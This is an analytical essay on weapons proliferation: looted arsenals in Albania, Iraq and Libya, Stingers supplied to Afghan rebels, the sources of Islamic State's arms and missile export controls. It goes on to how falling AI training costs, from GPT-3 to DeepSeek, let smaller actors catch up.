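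Many of the looted guns went to Kosovo, where ethnic Albanians were fighting Serbian rule. *You Have Removed the Devil From Our Door* (Faltas and Paes, 2003), an assessment of a UN weapons collection project, reports that traffickers moved a considerable part of the guns there through the northern prefectures of Shkodra and Kukes during the 1999 crisis. Others went to ethnic Albanians in Macedonia and to markets overseas. An April 2003 report in the Herald-Standard, *Abandoned arsenal rapidly finding its way into civilian hands in Iraq*, says that militants in Kosovo and Macedonia were believed to have as many as 150,000 of them. By 2005 the Albanian authorities had recovered nearly 223,000 guns, about 41 per cent of the total. In April 2021 police in Tirana found 18 sites where a gang stored and modified military weapons, and most such caches can still be traced to the 1997 looting.

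The losses in Iraq in 2003 were probably several times larger, though the figure is an estimate. The Small Arms Survey's *From Chaos to Coherence?* (2004) added 850,000 reservists to the Iraqi army's peak strength of about a million soldiers and assumed 2.25 firearms per person, which gives about 4.2 million guns. Soldiers and looters carried off many of these when Saddam Hussein's government fell. IWPR's *Gun Traders Do Brisk Business* describes an army sergeant who had run an arsenal. When the government fell, he had his brother and son move the weapons to his house, and he became a dealer.

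The guns looted from Iraq's arsenals depressed prices for only a few weeks. A Kalashnikov cost $150 to $300 in the month before the invasion, $25 to $150 in April and May, and $200 to $300 again within six months. By early summer, foreign guns were reportedly entering Iraq through Iran and Syria, because Iraqis wanted more guns than the looted arsenals had supplied. Killicoat and Chivers give a lower pre-war price of $80 to $150, which shows how rough such figures are, but they also describe a short dip, followed by a rise to $400 to $800 by 2006.

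In Libya, fighters and civilians took over most of the state's weapons during the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, which makes the number especially hard to estimate. A panel of UN experts investigated where the weapons went. Fox News' *UN panel*, a 2013 report on the findings, lists west Africa, Syria and the Gaza Strip among the destinations and says the proven and suspected transfers involved more than 12 countries. A Security Council briefing published by UNSMIL, the UN mission in Libya, confirms that the panel thought the weapons were still spreading into new territory. Inside Libya, demand for military rifles fell once the fighting ended. A Belgian-designed FN FAL, which had cost thousands of dollars at the height of the war, sold for $500 to $800 by February 2012.

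### Why the Soviet collapse hardly shows in prices

Killicoat found no significant effect of the Soviet Union's collapse on Kalashnikov prices, although many people believed it had flooded the world with cheap guns. Prices in 1991–95, adjusted for other factors, were about $41 lower than in the other periods, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Weaponomics* (Killicoat 2007), the World Bank version, concludes more cautiously in its abstract that the collapse did not have "as large an impact on weapon prices as is generally believed".

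Killicoat's explanation is that guns last and people resell them. During the cold war the superpowers armed their allies, but the weapons regularly ended up with dealers who sold to buyers on any side. A global second-hand market therefore existed long before 1991, so one more source of supply made little difference.

Other evidence supports the point about resale. *Measuring the Scope and Scale of Illicit Arms Trafficking* (Vázquez del Mercado, Scaturro and Goodwin, 2025) cites estimates that the new small arms bought each year amount to only about 1 per cent of those in circulation. It also reports that many of the 30,000 M-16 rifles the United States sent to El Salvador's government during its civil war are still in use, some by gangs. North Vietnam captured more than 2.1 million American small arms when South Vietnam fell in 1975, and these turned up around the world for over a decade.

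The statistical finding is weak. Killicoat points out that he had only one period before the collapse, with 45 prices, compared with at least 78 in each later period. His figures are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about $100, a quarter of the average price in the late 1980s, to a rise of about $18.

The comparison may also understate the effect of the Soviet collapse, because Killicoat's variable compares 1991–95 with the other three periods combined, two of which came after the collapse. If former Soviet stocks were still reaching the market in 2000, they would have lowered prices in the comparison periods too, and the difference would look small even if the total effect was large.

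Prices not adjusted for inflation are inconclusive. Of the 44 countries in the dataset with a price in both 1986–90 and 1991–95, rifle prices fell in 14, rose in 18 and stayed the same in 12. Some of the falls were steep, such as those from $500 to $100 in Kenya, from $500 to $200 in Uganda and from $150 to $12 in Angola. A worldwide flood of guns should have lowered prices more widely, but the collapse may have made a large difference in a few places and very little elsewhere.

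Average prices can also miss a large release of weapons. Some four million guns escaped state control in Iraq, but the price recovered within months, so a five-year average would barely show the drop. A stable price can hide an enormous transfer of weapons if demand rises at the same time, as it did in much of the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia in the early 1990s.

If Killicoat is right about resale, the Soviet collapse mattered less because earlier releases had already made so many guns available. That is different from saying rifles spread because they are cheap to make.

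A later release of guns made less difference to someone who wanted a single rifle than to an armed group. A criminal in the Balkans in the late 1990s could probably have bought a rifle without the looting in Albania, since Killicoat's price for Serbia and Montenegro in that period is $250. But at that price, the 150,000 guns that reportedly reached militants in Kosovo and Macedonia would have cost $37.5 million, and so large an order would have pushed the price up. Without the looted depots, the militants would have needed much more money, a patron or several more years to arm themselves on the same scale.

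## Weapons supplied to rebels in Afghanistan and Syria

A rebel group with a patron can get weapons without buying them or waiting for a chance to loot an army depot. The patron decides which weapons the group gets and when, but has much less control over where they go next. The United States lost track of many of the anti-aircraft missiles it sent to Afghanistan in the 1980s. Some of the weapons that the United States and Saudi Arabia bought for rebels in Syria in the 2010s ended up with Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria.

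### Stingers for the mujahideen

The Stinger is an American heat-seeking missile that one person can carry and fire from the shoulder at an aircraft. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001), the launcher and missile together weigh 35 pounds, and the earliest version had a range of about 4,000 metres. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to send Stingers to the mujahideen, the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army. The CIA supplied the missiles and worked with Pakistan's intelligence service to train the rebels.

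The risk was obvious at the time. Schroeder points out in *Global efforts to control MANPADS* (man-portable air defence systems) that the United States was refusing to sell Stingers to Jordan and Saudi Arabia for fear that terrorists would get hold of them. Meanwhile, the CIA was distributing the same missile to rebel groups over which it had little direct control.

The mujahideen could not have made a missile like the Stinger, and most of their alternatives also came from the CIA. It gave them British Blowpipe missiles and Soviet ones, which it reportedly got from a corrupt Polish general. Without the Stinger, they would probably have fought on with less effective missiles. How much difference that would have made to the war is disputed. Small Wars Journal argues that the Stinger worked well against aircraft but had little or no effect on the Soviet decision to withdraw.

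Estimates of how many Stingers the CIA supplied vary widely. Small Arms Survey's *Big Issue, Big Problem?* (2004) and StrategyPage give about 1,000, and the Iran Times gives 1,200. *FIM-92 Stinger*, an entry in the guide to small arms by the German research institute BICC, gives nearly 500 but mentions other estimates of 1,500 to 2,000.

The lower estimates are hard to reconcile with the missile's reputation. Schroeder cites a count of nearly 270 Soviet planes and helicopters shot down by Stingers. The Iran Times reports that the rebels had used only about 180 Stingers by the Soviet withdrawal in 1989, too few to have shot down 270 aircraft. StrategyPage's figures leave about half of the 1,000 missiles unused in 1989, so the rebels would have shot down one aircraft for roughly every two missiles fired. That rate is possible, but the aircraft count may well be inflated.

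### What the buy-back recovered

Some Stingers went astray before the war ended. The Small Arms Survey estimates that 16 to 30 reached Iran. The Iran Times reports that Iran seized them and that letters from Pakistan's president failed to get them back, though one theory was that rebels had sold them. The suppliers then adopted a rule, described in the Los Angeles Times (1988), that they would not issue a second missile until they had evidence that the rebels had used the first. If some 500 missiles were still unfired a year later, the rule came too late or worked badly.

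The mujahideen also passed missiles on, and Slate lists rebel groups in Tajikistan, Chechnya and Algeria among the recipients. The Christian Science Monitor's *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market* reports that dealers in a Pakistani border town put the going price for a missile at about $80,000.

After the Soviet withdrawal, the CIA tried to buy the Stinger missiles back. BICC describes a $55 million programme for around 300 of them, or about $183,000 each, more than twice the dealers' price. BICC believes the United States collected most of the Stingers it had delivered, but the Iran Times reports that it recovered very few. The Small Arms Survey estimates that 200 to 600 were never recovered.

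As a rough estimate, if the CIA supplied 1,000 Stingers, the rebels fired 500 and the programme recovered all 300 it was meant to, about 200 were still missing. That is at the bottom of the Survey's range and roughly fits what officials and reporters found later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*, American intelligence estimated in 2001 that the Taliban still had about 100. Paracha (2002), in *26 Stingers Retrieved, 200 Still Missing*, reported that the US army had paid a Pakistani tribesman $120,000 apiece for 26 and that more than 200 were still missing. In January 2005 the Afghan intelligence service was offering to buy any that turned up, working or not, according to the Associated Press' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles*.

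Many of them may not have worked by then. A Stinger needs a battery to power its electronics before launch, and each battery lasts only a few minutes once activated. Unused batteries had a shelf life of at least ten years according to American government reports, and about 20 according to the manufacturer. Replacements are difficult to improvise, according to the Small Arms Survey, because manufacturers design each battery for the particular weapon and build it into a unit that also cools the missile's sensor. Unlike a Kalashnikov, which can last for decades, a rebel's missile becomes less useful over time unless someone with the right parts maintains it.

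### What Islamic State was fighting with

The evidence for Syria and Iraq is much better because investigators examined the weapons themselves. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) covers work along the group's front lines from July 2014 to November 2017. The investigators spent 111 days inspecting weapons that Iraqi and Kurdish forces had recovered. They photographed each item and recorded the location and factory marks. For items of particular interest, they sent the serial or lot number to the government or company that had made them and asked who had bought them.

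The study is often cited as covering more than 40,000 items. Nearly all of these were rounds of ammunition, so the results for weapons rest on a much smaller number:

| | Weapons | Ammunition |
|---|---|---|
| Number recorded | 1,832 | 40,984 |
| Soviet-type (Warsaw Pact) calibres | 97% | 87% |
| Made in EU states that were once in the Warsaw Pact | over 30% | over 20% |
| Made in 2010 or later | under 2% | over 15% |

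China and Russia made more than half of the weapons and ammunition combined. The United States made only 2 per cent of the weapons, even though Islamic State's propaganda often showed captured American rifles. Conflict Armament Research suggests that other fighters may have kept or resold these prized rifles before its teams arrived.

Press reports sometimes mixed up these figures. DW's *'Islamic State' has weapons made in the EU* (2017) first attributes more than a third of the group's weapons to EU states, but later gives the study's figure of more than 30 per cent. That figure covers only weapons; the figure for ammunition is about 21 per cent. The Week's *Where does Islamic State get its weapons?* applies a figure of 90 per cent to weapons, ammunition and bomb-making chemicals together. In the study, the 90 per cent refers to the calibre of the weapons and ammunition. It does not cover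 chemicals, most of which came through Turkey.

The sample also has limits. In Syria the investigators could work only in Kurdish-held territory in the north-east, and only until September 2015. A single cache near Mosul contained 183 Chinese machine guns, about 14 per cent of all the weapons recorded in Iraq, so one find could change a country's share. More importantly, the country that made a gun is often not the one that supplied it to the region. A Romanian-made rifle might have come from an Iraqi depot, a Syrian rebel or a dealer.

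### From the factory to Islamic State in two months

The traces are more informative than the shares because they show who bought particular weapons. The United States and Saudi Arabia bought Soviet-type arms in eastern Europe and apparently passed them to Syrian opposition groups, with Jordan and Turkey as intermediaries. To get export licences, both buyers had signed end-user certificates, in which a buyer states that it will use the weapons itself and promises not to transfer them without the seller's consent. Bulgaria and Romania told the investigators that their sales had carried such conditions, and the United States did not notify the sellers before passing the weapons on.

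In the fastest case, a guided anti-tank missile exported to the US Army reached Islamic State in Iraq, by way of the Syrian war, within 59 days. Bulgaria exported the missile on 12 December 2015 through an American dealer, Kiesler Police Supply. Iraqi police recovered its launch tube from Islamic State during the battle of Ramadi, which ended on 9 February 2016. A Syrian rebel group later published a photograph of its fighters with a missile from the same lot, whose serial number was only 79 higher.

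The missile was diverted twice. From Bulgaria's point of view, the first diversion came when the United States gave the missile to someone Bulgaria had not authorised. For the United States, that transfer was patron supply, and the diversion came when Islamic State got the missile. Conflict Armament Research could not establish how Islamic State got it. It mentions capture in battle and mergers between rebel groups as likely routes, and could not rule out direct supply from Jordanian or Turkish territory.

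The route is clearer for some Romanian anti-tank rockets. Romania delivered 9,252 of them to the US Army in December 2014. In June 2016 Islamic State defeated the New Syrian Army, which the United States had armed and trained to fight it, and released a video of the captured equipment. A crate in the video carried the lot number of the Romanian delivery. Iraqi forces in Fallujah recovered rockets from the same lot at almost the same time, so Islamic State had probably obtained others earlier.

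The conditions on the weapons supplied to the rebels varied, so AFP's *US, Saudi-bought arms from EU fell into IS hands* (2017) is too sweeping when it describes the transfers as illegal. Some Romanian weapons that reached Islamic State had gone to an American company in 2002 and 2003 under import certificates that did not prohibit it from passing them on.

### Looted or supplied

Even so, foreign patrons may not have provided most of Islamic State's arsenal. Reuters' *Arms supplied by U.S., Saudi ended up with Islamic State, researchers say* (2017) reports that the group looted most of its weapons from the Iraqi and Syrian armies, as does DW. Conflict Armament Research accepts that looting was extensive but found it difficult to prove. It traced at least 12 per cent of the recorded weapons to Iraqi government stocks, mainly through a pre-2003 Iraqi arsenal mark found on 171 of them. Of the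 67 replies about weapons from supplier governments, 42 indicated a sale to Iraq. This supports the looting account, but the investigators chose which items to trace, so that proportion may not hold for the whole arsenal.

The ages of the weapons support the same conclusion. More than 60 per cent of those with a known date of manufacture were made before 1990. Islamic State could have armed its fighters with rifles even if the United States and Saudi Arabia had sent nothing to Syria, because old Soviet-type guns were common throughout the region.

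Anti-tank weapons were different, in that nearly 40 per cent of the two main types of anti-tank rocket found in Iraq were made in 2014 or later. Conflict Armament Research concludes that foreign supplies to Syria gave the group weapons "in numbers far beyond" what it could have captured on the battlefield. That conclusion may be too strong, because the American and Saudi purchases it traced came from EU states, which made less than a fifth of the rockets dating from 2014 onwards. Iran and China made many of the others, and some of those may have come from Iraqi or Syrian government forces. The claim is more convincing for guided missiles, which are much harder to find in old depots.

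Patrons had often supplied the looted stocks originally as well. Near Ramadi, the investigators recorded 25 Czech rifles that Islamic State had held. The rifles had reached the Iraqi defence ministry in 2007 under an American government contract. Islamic State took them from an American ally, much as looters had emptied depots in Albania.

Islamic State could also make some weapons without a patron. It bought fertiliser, aluminium paste and other ordinary goods on the Turkish market and turned them into bombs on an unprecedented scale. It designed its own rocket launcher, but the rockets the investigators found with it were factory-made in Romania and modified by the group to fit. Low cost explains the bombs fairly well, but not the guided missiles.

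### Why so few countries could copy the missiles

Portable anti-aircraft missiles are much more expensive and complicated than rifles. Between 2003 and 2004 Greece, Italy and Britain were due to receive 1,007 Stingers for $89 million, or about $88,000 each. That is nearly 500 times the bulk price of a new Russian-made Kalashnikov. The missiles also take a long time and an enormous amount of money to develop, and taking a finished one apart does not reveal everything needed to manufacture one.

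In 2007 the Small Arms Survey identified only four owners of the technology besides Russia: China, France, Sweden and the United States. They had passed it to just six other states. The Survey found no unlicensed production of these missiles except from Soviet designs. By comparison, when it looked at countries making non-Soviet rifles, pistols, machine guns and simple light weapons from other countries' designs, it found that 29 per cent of cases were unlicensed or had unclear licensing.

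The figure of four owners is slightly misleading because the Survey counted only countries whose designs others also make. That is presumably why it left out Britain and Japan, which had both developed their own missiles. Its finding on copies is also open to challenge. Schroeder lists an illegal North Korean copy of the Stinger, and BICC names North Korea among the countries that some of the Afghan missiles reached. If the copy exists, North Korea may have used a diverted missile to make it, as Yugoslavia used diverted Soviet rifles to make its Kalashnikov.

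Slate's claim that the Soviet Union copied the Stinger is less plausible. Slate calls the Soviet SA-14 missile a virtual copy built from data and parts stolen from the Greek army. But according to the Small Arms Survey, the SA-14 went into mass production in 1978, three years before the Stinger.

The exception for Soviet designs is the most revealing evidence, because Soviet missiles were also hard to copy. Moscow licensed nine states to make them, and six were still producing them in 2007 after their licences had expired. The United States was more careful when it licensed a group of seven European countries to make the Stinger in 1988, fixing the number of missiles and barring sales outside the group. By 2004 the first mass-produced Soviet model, the SA-7, was in service in 59 countries, and the Stinger in 18. The SA-7 was simpler and 13 years older, which accounts for some of the difference.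 Still, as with the Kalashnikov, much of the unlicensed production began with a Soviet licence.

The harder a weapon is to copy, the more its spread depends on its holders' choices. This is true even for armed groups, which can make neither a good assault rifle nor a guided missile. If one government refuses to give a group rifles, the group can turn to dozens of other producers or to dealers with access to tens of millions of old guns. It has far fewer sources for missiles. In 2004 the Survey estimated that fewer than 100,000 complete portable anti-aircraft systems existed, and it cited a count of 13 armed groups confirmed to have them.

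Technologies that are difficult to make can still spread eventually. An early version of a Small Arms Survey research note reports that only four countries produced these missiles in the first 25 years of development. The number rose considerably over the next 25 years, and more than 30 countries have now made a complete system, produced important parts or upgraded an existing system. The note attributes most of this growth to licensed production and reverse engineering of early Soviet models. The difficulty therefore delayed states with some industry by decades, and the delay would probably have been longer if Moscow had granted fewer licences.

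### Whether the export controls worked

If so much depends on the holders, agreements among them should be more effective for missiles than for rifles. In December 2000 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their rules on arms exports, agreed to sell portable anti-aircraft missiles only to governments or their authorised agents. In effect, this banned members from supplying the missiles to rebels. Schroeder notes that the United States firmly opposed such a ban for small arms in general. The agreement also required exporters to ensure that buyers kept inventories of their missiles and stored them separately from the launchers.

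Governments took the problem more seriously after November 2002, when attackers fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa in Kenya and narrowly missed. According to the Small Arms Survey, Bulgaria had made the missiles in 1993 and sold them to Yemen, and smugglers apparently then took them to Somalia. The Wassenaar members then tightened their rules, banning private brokers and requiring buyers to keep their missile stores under 24-hour surveillance and let nobody enter alone. Nearly 95 countries had accepted these storage standards by 2007. The United States also began inspecting every exported Stinger each year, instead of 5 per cent of them.

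There is little evidence that the rules changed behaviour. State shipments to armed groups fell sharply, but Schroeder dates the fall to the end of the cold war, about a decade before the first agreement. None of the organisations that adopted the rules can enforce them or systematically check whether members follow them. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan make such missiles and belonged to none of these organisations. UN investigators accused Iran of sending dozens to an Islamist movement in Somalia.

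Destroying missiles has more measurable results. By early 2007 the United States had funded the destruction of about 21,000 missiles in other countries and secured promises to destroy another 8,000. The State Department programme that did this had cost less than $50 million over five years, less than the CIA spent buying back some 300 Stingers. Together, the missiles destroyed and promised were only about 4 to 6 per cent of the 500,000 to 750,000 thought to exist. The collapse of one government can also undo years of this work. After looters emptied Iraq's depots in 2003, American analysts tripled their estimate of missiles on the black market to 6,000.

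Better locks and export rules cannot recover a missile that is already missing. Robert Sherman, a former American arms control official, has proposed a device that would disable a missile unless its user entered a code that expired after a set time. A patron could then arm a rebel group for a month and, if the group sold the missiles, let them become useless. The 2003 Wassenaar rules called for controls of this kind on new designs as the technology became available, but in 2007 such controls were still only an idea.

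## Falling training costs, from GPT-3 to DeepSeek

Portable missiles took decades to spread because few countries could make them. Training one of the best AI models is also difficult and expensive, but the cost of reaching any particular level of ability falls several-fold each year. If this continues long enough, small companies and eventually individuals will be able to train models that only a few rich companies can afford today, regardless of what those companies release. This fall in cost is the best evidence in AI for the low-cost explanation.

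### Why a capability can spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. A developer first turns money into calculation, and the price and speed of chips determine how much calculation it gets. It then turns calculation into performance, and the quality of its algorithms determines how good the finished model is. If i is the money spent on computing, f_h the first conversion and f_a the second, the model's performance p is:

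p = f_a(f_h(i))

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. The performance per dollar of chips used for AI doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The cost of training a model to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard image test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of almost four each year.

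These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the richest developers can train more capable models than before. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with a certain capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company and eventually the individual, by which time the other two have much better models.

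A dangerous capability can therefore spread widely even if the leaders' advantage never shrinks. The leaders might use their better models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work everywhere, because in some fields, such as biology, attack may be much easier than defence.

The pattern has exceptions. Some tasks have a ceiling, and once the leaders reach it the others can catch up completely. Programs that read handwritten digits, for instance, have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. Also, not every dangerous capability has to start with the richest developers. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3, and similar tools could help in developing biological weapons.

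The basic model also assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms and chips, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. Holding budgets constant understates the leaders' advantage, since AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. The other two assumptions leave out release decisions, which affect both who learns about new methods and who gets finished models.

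### Holding back GPT-2, and the cost of GPT-3

GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was an early test of whether a developer could delay others by withholding a model. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version at first, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, that November. Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own model of the same size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

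OpenAI's caution had thus kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months. The two graduates built on the details OpenAI had published of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, and they used free computing from Google. The episode shows how little a developer gains by withholding the weights of a fairly cheap model after publishing the method.

Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020. Two years later Mosaic, a company that sold training services, claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Those figures imply that the cost fell a little more than threefold each year, though they combine an outside estimate with a seller's claim. Within four years of GPT-3's training, the capability had spread among companies. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 56 models, from 29 organisations,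 trained with more compute than GPT-3.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models at the time, and cost $5.576 million to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million.

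DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying the chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It used the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

| Stage of training | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from 14.8 trillion fragments of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Learning to answer users well (post-training) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
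| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training costs to predict that a model like V3 would take about 2.5 million chip-hours. It estimates the cost at only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes cheaper chip time. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a similar chip, Nvidia's H100, rented for $2.49 an hour in April 2026. At that price, DeepSeek's hours would cost $6.9 million.

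The figure is much less useful as a guide to what DeepSeek spent in total. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, which Epoch AI estimates at 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing leading models such as GPT-4. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, and the figure does not appear to include the cost of training that model.

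*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how quickly the computing time for experiments adds up. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training, the developers ran four trials in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. The trials used nearly 37,000 chip hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training.

Training DeepSeek's next model, R1, cost roughly $295,000 on top of the cost of V3's base model. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports about 198 hours on 512 chips for a first version, another 80 hours for R1 itself and 5,000 chip hours to prepare data. The $295,000 figure assumes a price of $2 per chip hour. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the first version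 started from V3's base model, so anyone repeating the work from scratch would have to pay for that model too, which brings the total to almost $5.9 million.

The true cost may be closer to $5.6 million for a competent follower than it was for DeepSeek, because the follower can read DeepSeek's technical report and skip many of the failed experiments. This saving exists only because DeepSeek chose to publish the report.

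### How fast the cost of a fixed ability falls

The cost of training frontier models is still rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. In a chart that the writer Dror Poleg keeps from Epoch AI's data, the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That is only a doubling each year, but the chart doesn't cover every model and may have missed the most expensive ones.

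Leading AI companies spend far more in total than any single training run costs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the infrastructure behind it between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Estimates of how fast followers' costs fall vary widely. The best-known estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 two years later. But the estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, so it misses later improvements such as training models to reason.

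In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the fall is about tenfold a year once all stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and tests become too easy within a few years, so old models are hard to compare with new ones.

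Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, finds an even faster rate by measuring catch-up directly. For each score on an index of ten tests, Scher identified the least training compute any model had used to reach it, and tracked how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Consistent with this trend, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba outperformed its predecessor from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute.

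Scher's method relies on very few models at each score, so the results are erratic. At one score the compute needed fell only about twofold a year, and at another almost 30,000-fold. Commenters on the forum LessWrong also objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, which makes catching up look easier than it is. Scher accepted this as an important limitation and settled on an overall estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

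DeepSeek's R1 may be an example of the gap between test scores and practical value. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) asserts that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas two open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same programming tasks as the best closed models. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if the paper is broadly right, open models became useful for such work well over a year later than the test scores suggested.

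DeepSeek's figures suggest a rate between the low and high estimates. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and V3 cost $5.6 million 21 months later, training costs fell about fivefold a year. The true rate could be higher, since V3 was the better model, or lower, since the GPT-4 figure may include expenses that DeepSeek left out.

### Training a model and running one

Running costs have also fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given test score with a finished model has fallen about fivefold to tenfold a year. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag in practical use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests than large ones.

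The delay may also be growing for the most capable open models. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), a specialist in running AI on personal computers, forecasts that a model running on a gaming card will match GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models, in roughly 18 months. This is one practitioner's guess.

These figures apply only to models that a developer has already trained and released, so they are not evidence that advanced AI is now cheap enough for anyone.

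*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could probably no longer restrain AI by monitoring large computing clusters if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. How soon one chip might be enough depends on how far training costs have to fall and how quickly they fall.

### How long a smaller budget has to wait

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the wait. Suppose that training a model with some capability costs C today, and that the cost falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it will be C divided by r to the power of t. An actor with a budget of B can afford the training once the cost has fallen to B, which gives:

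years = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a training run costs $100 million today and the cost falls threefold a year, a developer with $50 million has to wait about 7.6 months, one with $1 million has to wait 4.2 years, and one with $10,000 has to wait more than eight years. The table adds three other rates, which match Ho's best guess and the two ends of Ho's range.

| Budget | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | 50-fold a year |
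|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1 year | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| $1 million | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| $10,000 | 13.3 years | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.4 years |

If the original developer releases the weights, none of these actors has to wait, which helps those with small budgets much more than those with large ones. The developer with $1 million saves 6.6 times as much time as the one with $50 million at every rate in the table, because the ratio of their waits doesn't depend on r. A state or company that can spend the full $100 million saves only the time needed to prepare and train its own model.

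If training costs fell fivefold each year, the rate DeepSeek's figures suggest, someone with $10,000 would have to wait about four years after V3's release to train an equivalent model. DeepSeek made that wait unnecessary by letting anyone download V3's weights, although running a model this large takes much more than a gaming computer.

In some ways, the formula makes catching up look easier than it is. It counts only the cost of the final training run. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. The formula also assumes that a small actor has the necessary data and skills, and that costs keep falling at the same rate for years.

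In other ways it makes catching up look too hard. Budgets can grow, and the estimates from Ho and Scher count only the fall in compute needed, not the fall in chip prices. A small actor may also not need to train anything, because another developer might release a similar model first. Open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones on average, so waiting for a release has recently been by far the quickest route.

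### Whose decisions make training cheap

Much of the fall in costs depends on what other people choose to share or sell. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, which DeepMind published in 2022. If Google and DeepMind had kept these methods secret, others would probably have found something similar eventually, but the measured cost would have fallen more slowly in the meantime.

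Leading developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Even so, secrecy seems to delay skilled rivals only by months. Ho points out that, despite limited public information, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months. People without those skills have to wait until someone publishes a method they can follow.

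Published methods may also help small developers less than large ones. In the experiments that Ho discusses, the Transformer was about six times as efficient as an older design in very small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If other improvements also help larger runs more, costs will fall more slowly for small budgets, and the poorest actors will wait even longer than the table suggests.

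Renting chips also makes training cheaper. A developer that needs 2,000 chips for two months can rent them from a cloud company instead of buying them. Plenty of computing capacity exists outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A cloud company that rents out chips sells computing for every purpose and may not know what a customer is training, so it is not releasing an AI capability in the same sense as a developer that publishes weights. But it can refuse customers, and export rules can require it to. Pilz and colleagues think that a few cloud companies probably own a large share of AI compute, so a joint refusal could make training much harder for anyone without their own chips. A refusal by one company would have little effect if its competitors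 kept renting out chips.

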